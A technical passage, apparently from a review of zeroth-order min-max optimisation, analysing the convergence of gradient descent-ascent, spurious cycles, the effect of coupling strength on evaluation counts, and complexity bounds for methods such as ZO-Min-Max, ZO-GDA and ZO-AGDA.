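This is because the eigenvalues split into two groups as r grows. One group grows in proportion to r and has the signs of the eigenvalues of f_yy, which are all negative only if y is at a strict local maximum. The other group approaches the eigenvalues of −(f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx). When y is at a maximum, the matrix in brackets is the Hessian of the local worst-case function, so these eigenvalues are negative only if that function curves upwards. In the quartic, the eigenvalues at (0, 0) are approximately 2r and 4 for large r, and both are positive.

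In practice, users do not know in advance how large the ratio must be, because r\* and r₀ depend on second derivatives at points the solver has not yet found. Choosing a very large ratio to be safe slows the solver, because the curvature in y limits the y-step, so a larger r requires smaller steps in x. The convergence result is also local, and Fiez and Ratliff note that the region from which GDA converges could be arbitrarily small.

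Their stochastic version allows zero-mean gradient noise with variance at most proportional to 1 + ‖z‖². If the ratio r is fixed and the step sizes α_n satisfy Σ α_n = ∞ and Σ α_n² < ∞, GDA converges locally to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium with probability 1. The printed theorem allows any positive ratio, but the proof requires r > r\*.

### Cycles that attract

Making unwanted critical points unstable does not guarantee that GDA reaches a solution, because it may settle into a cycle. Fiez and Ratliff acknowledge that their results do not exclude this. Hsieh and colleagues give an example in which GDA cycles even though f is almost bilinear:

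f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with a small ε > 0.

The only critical point is (0, 0), where y is at a local minimum, and it is unstable. Along the limiting differential equation, the coupling terms cancel, and ‖z‖²/2 changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). On a circle of radius R, the averages of y² and y⁴ are R²/2 and 3R⁴/8, so the average rate is

(εR²/2)(1 − 3R²/4).

The distance from the origin therefore grows when R² < 4/3 and shrinks when R² > 4/3, so trajectories from both sides approach a cycle of radius about 1.15. Hsieh and colleagues call such a set a spurious attractor because it attracts the method but contains no critical point.

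Extragradient steps do not solve this problem. For small ε and a constant step η, they multiply ‖z‖² by an additional factor of about 1 − η² per step. If η > ε, this suppresses the cycle, but the iterates then converge to (0, 0), which is not a solution. If η is smaller than ε or shrinks towards zero, the cycle remains.

Nor can any step-size ratio remove the cycle. With y moving r times as fast as x, the limiting equation for y is

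y″ + ry = rε(1 − 3y²)y′.

This is a form of the van der Pol equation, a standard model of self-sustained oscillations, and it has an attracting cycle for every r > 0. But a larger ratio r makes the cycle less harmful. When ε√r is small, x swings between about −1.15/√r and 1.15/√r. For ε = 0.01, the worst case F reaches 4.3 along the cycle when r = 1, but only 0.22 when r = 100. The minimum of F is 0.0025, at x = 0.

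Another example from Hsieh and colleagues is

f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), with φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

This example has a stable critical point near (0.08, 0.4). An unstable cycle surrounds the point, and an attracting cycle lies further out. Trajectories that start outside the unstable cycle cannot reach the critical point, and noise can push trajectories that start inside out of the cycle. Hsieh and colleagues describe the point as the desired min-max solution. However, the second derivative in y there is about 0.37, so y is at a local minimum, and this is another stable point that does not solve the problem. The example still shows that a cycle can prevent most trajectories from reaching a stable point.

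In simulations, adaptive methods such as Adam also failed on both functions. Hsieh and colleagues consider it an open question whether such cycles occur in large-scale machine learning.

### Which results hold for function values

Attraction to unwanted points has been proved for at least one zeroth-order method. Hsieh and colleagues show that their one-point method converges to any given attractor with probability as close to 1 as desired, if it starts near enough to the attractor, its steps are small enough, and the step sizes and smoothing radius shrink as described earlier. The attractor can be a wanted critical point, an unwanted one or a cycle. The theorem assumes that f and its gradient are Lipschitz, so applying it to the quartic requires changing f far from its critical points.

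The theorem does not cover constant steps, but a direct calculation shows the same behaviour for random directions near (0, 0). Take 100 copies of the quartic's quadratic part:

f(x, y) = Σ_i (2x_i² + 4x_i y_i + y_i²).

Suppose that function values are exact, μ is small and the solver draws independent unit directions for x and y. With W = ‖x‖² + (3/2)xᵀy + ‖y‖² as a measure of squared distance from the origin, one step gives

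E W′ ≤ [1 − 2α + 8(4s − 3)α²] W.

With ten directions per player, the noise factor s is 10.9, and the expected value of W shrinks at every step if α is below 0.006. Random directions therefore do not help the method escape, because their noise vanishes along with the gradient. Errors in the function values persist, so they could eventually push the iterates out, but this may take a very long time with small steps.

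A large smoothing radius μ can remove the unwanted attractor. For the original quartic, a central difference in y returns the true slope plus μ²(8 − 6y)/6. With μ = 0.1, this only shifts the attractor from y = 0 to y = 0.0067. As μ grows, the attractor moves towards the unstable critical point, and at μ ≈ 0.51 they merge and disappear. At μ = 0.52, the only critical point left is about 0.08 from the true local saddle point. This effect depends on the function, and the right radius is not known in advance.

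Fiez and Ratliff's results on step-size ratios carry over in part. Their stochastic theorem requires unbiased gradient estimates. With μ fixed, two-point estimates along one joint direction from the unit sphere are unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed function. If f has a Lipschitz gradient and any errors in its values have mean zero and bounded variance, the noise also meets the theorem's condition. The theorem then guarantees local convergence to the differential Stackelberg equilibria of the smoothed function, for large enough r and suitably shrinking steps. For a quadratic f, these are also the equilibria of f.

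Less is known about whether zeroth-order GDA avoids unstable points. For exact gradients and α < 1/L, Daskalakis and Panageas prove that the set of starting points from which GDA converges to an unstable critical point has volume zero. Near such a point, these starting points lie on a lower-dimensional surface. Because the GDA map is locally invertible, tracing this surface back through earlier steps cannot produce a set of positive volume. In the quartic, this result rules out convergence to (−0.59, 0.59) from almost every starting point, but it does not rule out convergence to (0, 0), which is stable when r = 1.

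Flokas and colleagues prove a similar result for minimisation with coordinate differences and exact function values. For any initial smoothing radius, the starting points from which their method converges to a strict saddle, a critical point where f curves downwards in some direction, have volume zero. The proof treats the shrinking radius as an additional variable. A version that adds small random perturbations is guaranteed to take at most on the order of d/ε² function evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a point where the gradient norm is at most ε and f has almost no downward curvature.

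The avoidance result probably extends to GDA, because when the radius is zero, adding it as a variable leaves the eigenvalues of I + αJ unchanged, so unstable points remain unstable. But Flokas and colleagues do not treat min-max problems, and their proof of convergence to a minimiser cannot carry over directly because it relies on each step lowering f, apart from a small error. In GDA, one player lowers f while the other raises it.

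For random directions, the theorem to extend would be Hsieh and colleagues' avoidance result for first-order methods. It requires bounded noise that pushes in every direction with at least a fixed strength, and its proof needs a bias no larger than the order of the step size. Two-point estimates with exact function values can satisfy the bounds on noise and bias if μ_n shrinks in proportion to α_n, but their noise disappears at critical points and so does not push the iterates away from them. With noisy function values, the noise is present everywhere, but dividing by a shrinking μ_n makes it unbounded. Zeroth-order GDA with random directions probably still avoids unstable points when its steps are small, but this does not follow from either theorem.

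## How the number of evaluations grows with interaction strength

In the bilinear game, which has coupling but no curvature, GDA never converges. Without coupling, it is just two separate gradient descents. Most problems have both curvature and coupling, and there GDA can converge, but strong coupling makes it slow. The simplest function that shows how slow is

f(x, y) = ‖x‖²/2 + b xᵀy − ‖y‖²/2,

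where x and y have d entries each. This is d copies of the two-variable example with a = c = 1, so the interaction strength is b².

### Exact gradients

The gradients are x + by and bx − y, so a simultaneous step of size η gives

x′ = (1 − η)x − ηby and y′ = (1 − η)y + ηbx.

In the sum of the squared lengths, the terms with xᵀy cancel, which leaves

‖z′‖² = [(1 − η)² + η²b²] ‖z‖² = [1 − 2η + η²(1 + b²)] ‖z‖².

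The curvature supplies the pull, −2η, and the coupling supplies most of the overshoot, η²(1 + b²). GDA therefore converges only if η < 2/(1 + b²). It is fastest at half that limit, η = 1/(1 + b²), where each step multiplies the squared distance by b²/(1 + b²). To reduce the squared distance to a fraction ε of its starting value, GDA needs

log(1/ε) / log(1 + 1/b²)

steps. This is never more than (1 + b²) log(1/ε), and it comes close to that value when b is large.

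The same calculation covers other curvatures. For (a/2)‖x‖² + b xᵀy − (c/2)‖y‖², let the step sizes be η/a for x and η/c for y, and measure distance by a‖x‖² + c‖y‖². Every formula then holds with b²/(ac) in place of b², so the number of steps grows like 1 + b²/(ac). If the coupling term is xᵀBy for a matrix B, the largest singular value of B replaces b.

Liang and Stokes (2018) proved that this slowdown is unavoidable for simultaneous GDA with one fixed step size in *Interaction Matters*. If the coupling in the function above is a full-rank square matrix C, each step leaves at least a fraction m/(1 + m) of the squared distance for any step size, where m is the smallest eigenvalue of CᵀC. For C = bI, this fraction is b²/(1 + b²), the best factor found above. Liang and Stokes also prove an upper bound near any saddle point where f is strongly convex–concave. The step size they recommend with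 this bound is 1/(1 + b²) for the test function.

### Estimated gradients

Now suppose that the solver estimates each player's gradient from q random unit directions with forward differences and exact function values. The mean step is still the GDA step, but the noise factor s = 1 + (d − 1)/q inflates the squared length of the estimates. Because f is quadratic with unit curvature, the result is exact for every smoothing radius μ:

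E‖z′‖² = [1 − 2η + η²(1 + b²)s] ‖z‖² + η²d²μ²/(2q).

The last term comes from the curvature of f between the two points of each difference. Setting it aside, the step limit falls to 2/(s(1 + b²)) and the best step to 1/(s(1 + b²)), where each step removes a fraction 1/(s(1 + b²)) of the expected squared distance. With a separate base value for each player, a step takes 2(q + 1) evaluations. The total is about

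2(q + 1) s (1 + b²) log(1/ε)

evaluations.

The factors for dimension and interaction strength therefore multiply. The product (q + 1)s equals d + q + (d − 1)/q, which is smallest at q = √(d − 1), where it is (1 + √(d − 1))². For large d and a good choice of q, the total is thus close to 2d(1 + b²) log(1/ε). Forward differences along the coordinates have no noise from random sampling and take 2(d + 1) evaluations per step, so they lead to a similar total. Random directions use fewer evaluations per step but need more steps, so the total still includes the factor d.

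The table shows the totals for d = 20 and q = 5, which gives s = 4.8. Each entry of x and y starts at a random point between −3 and 3, so the squared distance from the saddle point is 120 on average. The worst-case function is F(x) = (1 + b²)‖x‖²/2, and the target is a value within 10⁻⁶ of its minimum. The average value of F is guaranteed to meet this target once the average squared distance falls to 2 × 10⁻⁶/(1 + b²).

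| b | GDA steps, exact gradients | Evaluations, coordinate differences | Evaluations, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 2,300 | 95,000 | 130,000 |
| 30 | 22,000 | 930,000 | 1.3 million |
| 100 | 270,000 | 11 million | 16 million |

The number of evaluations grows slightly more than a hundredfold from b = 10 to b = 100, because F also becomes steeper, so the same error in F requires a smaller distance. In experiments with b up to 100, Miyagi and colleagues also find that existing descent-ascent methods are slow when the interaction is strong.

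The term with μ limits the final accuracy. At the best step size, the error in F levels off at d²μ²/(8qs), or about 2μ² in this example, so μ = 10⁻⁴ is small enough. If each function value also has an independent error of standard deviation σ, this level rises by about d²σ²/(qsμ²). Neither contribution depends on b, because the smaller steps that strong coupling requires also average out more noise. Reducing the error further requires even smaller steps.

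### Unequal step sizes

The factor b² in these results depends on the two players taking equal steps. Let x take steps of size α and y steps of size β, with

α + β = 2 and αβ = 1/(1 + b²).

With exact gradients, GDA then reaches the saddle point of the test function in two steps from any starting point. This is because the 2 × 2 matrix that acts on each pair (x_i, y_i) has zero trace and zero determinant, so its square is zero. For b = 100, β is just under 2 and α is about 0.00005.

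Estimated gradients are too noisy for such a large β, but unequal step sizes still help. With β = 1/s and α = 1/(3s(1 + b²)), y follows its best response bx while x moves slowly. Tracking the expected values of ‖x‖², xᵀy and ‖y‖² through one step shows that, for d = 20, q = 5 and any large b, ‖x‖² eventually shrinks by about 8% per step on average. At b = 100, reaching the target then takes about 4,000 evaluations instead of 16 million.

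This works so well because F curves equally in all directions, and x in effect performs gradient descent on F. Lee and colleagues construct a function with three variables on each side for which no choice of α and β avoids the factor b². Its core is a coupled pair with curvatures a and c and coupling b. It also contains an uncoupled variable with curvature a for the minimising player and one with curvature c for the maximising player. The argument has two parts:

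1. The coupled pair can converge only if the determinant of its update matrix is below 1. The determinant is 1 − αa − βc + αβ(ac + b²), so this requires 1/(αa) + 1/(βc) > 1 + b²/(ac).
2. Each step multiplies the uncoupled variables by 1 − αa and 1 − βc. Shrinking them by a factor of e thus takes about 1/(αa) and 1/(βc) steps, and at least one of these numbers is above (1 + b²/(ac))/2.

If α is small enough for the coupled variables, the uncoupled variable in x barely changes. A docking controller may well have parameters like this, whose effect on the score hardly depends on the wind.

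The third variable on each side is also uncoupled but has strong curvature, which limits the steps in the usual way. Let κ_x and κ_y be the ratios of the strongest to the weakest curvature within x and within y, and let κ_xy be Lee and colleagues' condition number for the coupling, |b|/√(ac) in this example. They prove that simultaneous GDA needs on the order of

(κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy²) log(1/ε)

steps in the worst case, and that suitable constant step sizes achieve this for every smooth strongly convex–concave function. The interaction strength thus adds to the difficulty within each player's own problem instead of multiplying it. An older bound used only a single condition number κ and gave κ², which can be far too high. If κ_x and κ_y are 10,000 and κ_xy is 100, the new bound is of order 10⁴ and the old one can be as high as 10⁸.

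Zamani, Abbaszadehpeivasti and de Klerk (2022), in *Convergence rate analysis of the gradient descent-ascent method*, had already found a convergence rate that separates the effects of curvature and coupling. The rate is exact for a single step on a large class of strongly convex–concave problems.

### Moving towards best responses

A black-box solver does not have to take gradient steps at all. Akimoto analyses the method from the quartic test, which runs two searches at each step. One looks for the best response x̂ to the current y, and the other for the best response ŷ to the current x. Both players then move part of the way:

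x′ = (1 − η)x + ηx̂ and y′ = (1 − η)y + ηŷ.

Any optimiser can carry out the searches, including one that uses only function values.

With exact best responses, this method runs into the same limit as GDA. In the test function, the best response to y is −by, so x̂ − x = −(x + by), which is the negative gradient. The same holds for y, so the method is identical to simultaneous GDA with step size η. For other quadratic functions, x̂ − x is a Newton step, the negative gradient multiplied by the inverse of the curvature matrix in x. The searches therefore remove the difficulties within each player's own problem, but not those caused by the coupling between players.

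Full steps (η = 1) therefore diverge if b > 1, as alternating best responses do. According to Akimoto, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains a controller against an adversary that disturbs it, takes such steps. Training either side better would not prevent this divergence, since even perfect best responses diverge.

The theorem covers smooth strongly convex–concave functions and measures progress by a quadratic approximation of the suboptimality error. Suppose first that f is quadratic and each search leaves at most a fraction ε̄ of the error in its best response. The theorem guarantees linear convergence if ε̄ < 1 and

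η < 2(1 − ε̄)/(1 + σ̄² − ε̄²),

where σ̄² generalises the interaction strength and equals b²/(ac) in the two-variable example. For ε̄ = 0, the limit is 2/(1 + σ̄²), and the best step is again half of it. For functions that are not quadratic, a second constant δ measures how much the slopes of the best responses differ from their values at the saddle point, and the condition becomes stricter. A local version of the theorem avoids δ.

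The condition on ε̄ is too weak, however. The proof compares the remaining search error with the distance to the saddle point, but the search only makes it small compared with the distance to the best response, which can be √(1 + b²) times as large. In the test function, suppose that x and y are perpendicular and equally long, and that a fraction e of each distance to the best response remains as an error pointing away from the saddle point. A step then multiplies the squared distance by

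(1 − η + ηe√(1 + b²))² + η²b²,

which is above 1 for every η if e ≥ 1/√(1 + b²). At b = 16, an error of about 6% is enough. Real search errors are unlikely to line up like this, but strong coupling does call for more accurate searches, which the printed condition does not show.

Akimoto tested the limit on the test function with ten variables per player and b = 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A simple evolution strategy performed the searches. It samples a random point near the current one and keeps it if it is no worse, and it adjusts the sampling distance so that about one attempt in five succeeds. Each setting had 50 trials, which ended when the suboptimality error fell to 10⁻⁵:

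- At η = 2/(1 + b²), no trial succeeded. At 79% of this limit, all of them did.
- About half the limit was the fastest setting for every b.
- The number of evaluations was proportional to 1/log(1 + b⁻²), as the calculation for exact gradients predicts. This expression is about 180 times larger at b = 16 than at b = 1.
- With b = 1 and between 5 and 80 variables per player, the number of evaluations was proportional to the dimension. The extra cost came from the searches, since the theorem gives a number of outer steps that does not depend on the dimension.

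The searches were accurate. In a check with 20 variables, 99% of them cut the squared distance to the best response to less than 0.5% of its starting value, which means the distance itself fell to less than about 7%.

In another test, Akimoto added terms to f that made δ larger than 5. The global theorem requires δ to be below 1, but the method still converged with small enough steps, so this condition is not necessary for convergence. Three coevolutionary algorithms, which evolve a population of candidates for x against a population for y, did worse, and none reached the target on the test function with b = 2.

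### Adapting the step size

A black-box solver does not know b, so it cannot compute the limit on η. Akimoto's method searches for a good step size during the run. The difference f(x, ŷ) − f(x̂, y) estimates the suboptimality error, and the searches already supply both values. Starting from η = 1, the algorithm repeats the following loop:

1. Keep η, multiply it by 1.1 (up to a maximum of 1) or divide it by 1.1, with equal probability.
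2. Run about 5 + 1/η steps with this value. Small steps need longer runs because each one changes the error only slightly.
3. Fit a line to the logarithm of the estimated error. Adopt the new η if the error falls at least as fast as before.
4. If the error is not falling with either the old or the new value, divide η by 1.1³. If it is clearly growing, also return to the point where the loop began.

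In the experiments, adapting the step took up to three times as many evaluations as the best fixed step, judged by the upper quartile of the trials. A fixed step does as well as adaptation only if it lies between a tenth of the limit and the limit. For b = 16, that means between 0.0008 and 0.0078, which is hard to guess in a few attempts. Adaptation removes the need to know b, but the number of evaluations still grows like b².

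### Alternating updates

Letting y respond to the new x changes the dependence on b. On the test function, the alternating form is

x′ = (1 − η)x − ηby and y′ = (1 − η)y + ηbx′.

Substituting shows that every step multiplies the quantity

Q = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖²/(1 − η) − ηb xᵀy/(1 − η)

by exactly (1 − η)². The coupling appears only in the definition of Q. As long as η²b² < 4(1 − η), Q is positive everywhere except at the saddle point and comparable to the squared distance, so the iterates converge at a rate that depends on b only through the choice of η. That condition allows steps of up to about 2/b for large b, compared with 2/b² for the simultaneous form. With η = 1/b, the number of steps is about (b/2) log(1/ε), so it grows with the square root of the interaction strength.

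*Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows the same gain near the saddle point of any smooth strongly convex–concave function. Alternating GDA needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps and simultaneous GDA needs κ² log(1/ε), where κ is the ratio of L, the largest of the curvature and coupling constants, to the smallest curvature. Strong coupling gives the update matrix complex eigenvalues, whose modulus stays below 1 under simultaneous updates only if the steps are very small. For alternating steps of size η ≤ 1/(2L), the complex eigenvalues have modulus at most √((1 − ημ_x)(1 − ημ_y)), where μ_x and μ_y are the smallest curvatures in x and y. This bound contains no coupling term. The paper illustrates the difference with the two-variable test function at b = 10, where alternating GDA converges much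 faster.

Far from the saddle point, the known guarantee is weaker. Lee and colleagues prove that alternating GDA needs at most on the order of

[κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy(√κ_x + √κ_y)] log(1/ε)

steps from any starting point. When all three condition numbers are of order κ, this is κ^1.5, compared with κ² for the simultaneous form. Zhang and colleagues prove the better rate of κ from any starting point for a class of functions with a bilinear coupling term, but Lee and colleagues conjecture that some functions that are not quadratic require more. A computer-assisted search for the worst case gave them an estimate of about κ^1.4, but such estimates may be too high for min-max problems.

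Their experiments show how large the difference can be. They used quadratic functions with 100 variables per player and curvatures between 0.01 and 1, tuned each method's step sizes by grid search, and counted gradient computations until the squared distance fell to 10⁻⁴. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

| κ_xy | Simultaneous GDA | Alternating GDA | Extragradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42,762 | 395 | 291 |
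| 100 | 104,221 | 568 | 309 |
| 200 | 416,823 | 777 | 348 |

Doubling κ_xy from 100 to 200 quadrupled the number of evaluations for simultaneous GDA but increased it by only 37% for alternating GDA. The smallest singular value of the coupling matrix also differed between the rows, so κ_xy may not explain all of the change.

Further modifications achieve a rate of κ from any starting point. Lee and colleagues compute the gradient for y at a point beyond the new x, and the gradient for x at a point beyond the new y. This reduces the bound to κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy, the same order as their lower bound for extragradient, with half as many gradients per step. Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026), in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, instead subtract half of each player's previous move from its new one. With alternating updates of size 1/(5L), they prove

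‖z_T − z\*‖² ≤ 6(1 − 1/(5κ))^T ‖z₀ − z\*‖²

after T steps. The same momentum with simultaneous updates needs on the order of κ^1.5 steps. Even simultaneous GDA can reach the rate κ if its step sizes vary and are sometimes negative, according to *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025). Order κ is the best possible for first-order methods on this class of functions.

Less is known when x and y have bounded ranges. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* gives the first proof that alternating GDA is faster in this setting. The proof covers bilinear games with an equilibrium in the interior of the ranges, and it covers other bilinear games only near an equilibrium.

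### Which gains carry over to function values

All these results on alternating updates assume exact gradients, as do the bounds of Liang and Stokes and the general bounds for simultaneous GDA, but Akimoto's theorem allows inexact searches that use only function values. Coordinate differences computed from exact function values have only a small bias, so the linear convergence rates should still hold for them until the error reaches a plateau set by μ.

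Random directions are a different matter. On the test function, with independent directions for the two half-steps, the expected value of Q after an alternating step is exactly

(1 − η)²Q + (s − 1)η² [‖x + by‖² + E‖bx′ − y‖²/(1 − η)].

For small steps, Q therefore changes by a factor of about 1 − 2η + (s − 1)η²(1 + b²), which is the simultaneous form with s − 1 in place of s. Unless s is close to 1, the best step is again of order 1/b², and alternation saves only a fraction 1/s of the evaluations. Using steps of order 1/b would require reducing s − 1 to the order of 1/b, which takes on the order of bd directions per estimate, compared with d for coordinate differences.

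Extragradient steps keep more of their advantage, provided the update is smaller than the trial step. With trial step η₁ and update η₂, the expected squared distance on the test function changes by the factor

1 − 2η₂[1 + η₁(b² − 1)] + η₂²s(1 + b²)[1 − 2η₁ + η₁²s(1 + b²)].

The first bracket shows that the coupling strengthens the pull towards the saddle point when b > 1. With η₁ = 1/√(s(1 + b²)) and the best η₂, the factor approaches 1 − 1/(2s²) for large b, as in the bilinear game, and the number of steps no longer grows with b. This result also depends on the simple form of the test function. The best η₂ is about 1/(2s^1.5 b), so an uncoupled variable with curvature 1 would shrink slowly, and the number of steps would again grow in proportion to b, though not b².

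The next table gives the number of evaluations at b = 100 and d = 20, with q = 5 for the random directions. The starting points and target are the same as before. Within each method, both players use the same step size.

| Updates | Coordinate differences | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 11 million | 16 million |
| Alternating GDA | 59,000 | 12 million |
| Extragradient | 7,000 | 28,000 |

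The choice of gradient estimate has little effect on the number of evaluations simultaneous GDA needs, but changes the number for alternating GDA by a factor of about 200. When function values are exact and coupling is strong, alternating GDA should therefore use coordinate differences, even though each step takes 42 evaluations instead of 12.

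## Evaluation counts for nonconvex–strongly-concave problems

The evaluation estimates for coupled problems have so far assumed that f is strongly convex in x, which is rarely true for a neural-network controller. If f is still strongly concave in y, each x has exactly one worst case, and the goal can be an ε-stationary point of F, where ‖∇F(x)‖ ≤ ε. Several zeroth-order methods have proven upper bounds on the number of evaluations needed to find such a point. These bounds depend on ε, κ = L/τ, and the numbers of variables in x and y, d₁ and d₂.

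### Why F is smooth

Let y\*(x) be the worst case for x, and suppose that y has no bounds, so that ∇_y f is zero there. F has a Lipschitz gradient because the worst case cannot jump:

1. Moving from x to x′ changes ∇_y f at the old worst case from zero to at most L‖x − x′‖.
2. By strong concavity, the gradient at a distance r from the maximiser has length at least τr. The new worst case is therefore at most κ‖x − x′‖ away from the old one.
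3. By Danskin's theorem, ∇F(x) = ∇_x f(x, y\*(x)). Its two arguments move by at most ‖x − x′‖ and κ‖x − x′‖, so ∇F changes by at most L(1 + κ)‖x − x′‖.

The Lipschitz constant of ∇F is thus at most L_F = L(1 + κ). In the two-variable example with a = c = 1, both L and κ equal √(1 + b²). The curvature of F is 1 + b² = κ² and the bound is κ² + κ, so the bound is nearly exact in relative terms when the coupling is strong.

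### Descent, tracking and estimation

Most of the proofs combine three estimates. Suppose that x takes steps of size α, function values are exact and μ is small.

**Descent in F.** The solver follows an estimate of ∇_x f(x, y), which differs from ∇F(x) by at most L‖y − y\*(x)‖. If α ≤ 1/(sL_F), where s is the noise factor, one step gives on average

E F(x′) ≤ F(x) − (α/2)‖∇F(x)‖² + (α/2)L²‖y − y\*(x)‖².

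**Tracking.** Let δ = ‖y − y\*(x)‖² be the squared tracking error. An ascent step brings y closer to the current worst case, but then x moves and the worst case moves with it. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Zeroth-order algorithms for nonconvex–strongly-concave minimax problems with improved complexities*, the journal version of their 2020 paper, prove that for ascent steps of size 1/(6L),

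E δ′ ≤ (1 − 1/(24κ)) δ + 24κ³ E‖x′ − x‖².

Old tracking errors therefore fade over about 24κ steps, while each move of x adds a new one.

The bias of the gradient estimates adds terms that vanish as μ goes to zero. The noise in the estimates enters through s, which limits α, and through the expected squared length of the x-step.

Summing the descent inequality over N steps bounds the average of ‖∇F‖² by about 2(F(x₀) − min F)/(αN), plus a contribution from the tracking errors. Those errors sum to at most a multiple of κδ₀ + κ⁴ Σ‖x′ − x‖², where δ₀ is the starting error. Each ‖x′ − x‖² is of order α²‖∇_x f‖², so the descent outweighs the tracking errors if α²L²κ⁴ is small, that is, if α is at most of order 1/(κ²L). With α of that order, the number of steps is of order κ²/ε². To reduce the total number of evaluations, a method has to take larger x-steps or use fewer evaluations per step.

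### ZO-Min-Max and its error floor

ZO-Min-Max, the method of Liu and colleagues, alternates one projected step in x with one in y. Its proof does not use F. It follows f plus a multiple of the squared length of the latest y-step, and it measures progress by the projected gradients of f in both variables. At a randomly chosen iterate, the expected square of this measure is at most of order

1/T + 1/b + d/q,

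where T is the number of iterations, b the number of data samples per estimate (not the coupling), q the number of random directions, and d the number of variables per player.

The 1/T term reflects the usual progress of gradient steps, and the other two come from the variance of the estimates. With b and q fixed, more iterations reduce only the first term. Bringing the whole bound down to ε² requires T and b of order 1/ε² and q of order d/ε². Each iteration takes about bq evaluations per player, so the total is of order d/ε⁶. If the function values are exact, the 1/b term disappears and the total falls to order d/ε⁴.

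Smaller steps do not remove the floor, because in the two-sided theorem the variance of the y-estimate has a coefficient of at least 2 for any step sizes. The variance bound is at least 4dη²/q, where η bounds the length of the gradients, so the theorem's bound is at least 8dη²/q. Projecting a gradient never lengthens it, so the squared measure cannot exceed 2η². The theorem is therefore informative only if q > 4d. The poisoning experiment uses five directions, so it would meet this condition only if d = 1.

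Much of this floor is an artifact of the bound, which does not account for how the noise from random directions can shrink near a stationary point. Data sampling and boundaries can still produce a real floor. When both gradients are unknown, the theorem also requires a smoothing radius of at most 1/(d√T), which is about 0.000045 for d = 100 and T = 50,000 iterations.

In the attack on image classifiers, the best weights y for a given perturbation have an exact solution, so Liu and colleagues could test tracking directly by comparing one ascent step per iteration with a full inner maximisation. The single step made slower progress at first but later reached almost the same attack loss. Imperfect tracking mattered little in the long run, although this inner problem is easy, with only four weights.

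### ZO-GDA and the fifth power of κ

ZO-GDA takes simultaneous steps. With its 2(d + 6) directions per player, Wang and colleagues can bound the noise relative to the gradient instead of using a fixed η:

E‖ĝ‖² ≤ 3‖∇f‖² + μ²L²(d + 6)³.

A number of directions proportional to d is then enough for every ε, and the error floor disappears. When function values are exact, the total number of evaluations is of order κ⁵(d₁ + d₂)/ε², compared with d/ε⁴ for ZO-Min-Max, where the dependence on κ is not worked out.

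The increase over the κ² of the first-order analysis seems to come from a loose coefficient in the proof by Wang and colleagues, though they attribute it to the choice of smoothing radii. Their descent inequality multiplies the squared tracking error by L²/L_F, which they then bound by L, whereas the coefficient in the outline above is αL²/2. Since α is far below 1/L_F, their inequality greatly overstates the effect of tracking errors, and α has to shrink to order 1/(κ⁴L) to compensate. The starting error in y contributes the fifth power. Taking the expectation before splitting the inner product, as in the outline, would restore κ² with the same estimates.

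The constants are also very large. The theorem sets

α = 1/(4 · 12⁴ κ²(κ + 1)²(L + 1)),

which is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for κ = 10 and L = 1. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used α = 0.01 with a nominal κ³ of 10. This is at least 38,000 times the step that the theorem would set for that κ.

Those experiments solve a distributionally robust classification problem in which x contains the classifier's parameters and y weights the data points to maximize the weighted loss. A penalty on uneven weights makes the problem strongly concave in y. On four data sets with 22 to 500 features, the zeroth-order methods reduced the objective and ‖∇F‖ about as well per iteration as the first-order methods, averaged over 500 runs. However, each zeroth-order estimate of the x-gradient used 10,000 samples per feature, while a first-order gradient used 10,000 in total. The runs therefore support the claim that enough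 evaluations can replace gradients, with the number of evaluations per step proportional to d, but they do not test the dependence on κ.

The weights in this problem have to sum to 1, and here the tracking proof has a gap. It uses the inequality

‖∇_y f(x, y)‖² ≤ 2L[F(x) − f(x, y)],

which fails when a constraint holds y back from a higher value. At such a worst case the right side is zero and the left side is not, so random directions keep adding noise. The theorem is safe if y is unconstrained or its best values lie in the interior. Otherwise, coordinate differences avoid the problem. They even take fewer evaluations, d₂ + 1 per estimate instead of 2(d₂ + 6) + 1.

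### One direction per estimate

*Zeroth-Order Alternating Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents ZO-AGDA, which updates the two players in turn, using one random direction for each. Each iteration needs only four evaluations, but the steps must be smaller by a factor of order d.

The method also needs less than strong concavity. It assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition in y,

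‖∇_y f(x, y)‖² ≥ 2τ[F(x) − f(x, y)],

under which the gradient can be small only where f is close to its maximum over y. The maximiser need not be unique. For example, −(y₁ + y₂ − x)²/2 satisfies the condition with τ = 2, although it is flat along the line where y₁ + y₂ = x. F still has a Lipschitz gradient, with constant L_F = L(1 + κ/2) in this analysis, because ∇_x f is the same at every worst case.

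Instead of treating tracking separately, the proof follows a single quantity,

V = F(x) + ½[F(x) − f(x, y)].

The bracket is the amount by which y falls short of the worst case. With a y-step β ≤ 1/(4d₂L_F) and an x-step α no larger than β/(32κ²) or 1/(10d₁L_F), V falls on average by at least (α/4)‖∇F(x)‖² per iteration, apart from smoothing errors. The number of evaluations is then at most of order

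(d₁ + κ²d₂) L_F/ε²,

which is κd₁ + κ³d₂ over ε² for fixed L. So a simple one-step method does not need κ⁵, even with the weaker condition on y. The third power also looks avoidable. The proof uses L_F to limit the y-step where the smaller constant L would do, and changing this would reduce κ³d₂ to κ²d₂.

### Several ascent steps for each descent step

ZO-GDMSA, the second method of Wang and colleagues, keeps y closer to the worst case by taking on the order of κ log(1/ε) ascent steps before every x-step, starting from the previous y. The x-step is then almost a gradient step on F, and only the smoothness of F limits its size. In the theorem, the x-step size is α = 1/(12L_F), which is 1/132 for κ = 10 and L = 1.

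The number of x-steps falls to order κ/ε². Each one takes on the order of d₁ evaluations for the gradient in x and κd₂ log(1/ε) for the search over y, so the total is of order

κ(d₁ + κd₂ log(1/ε))/ε².

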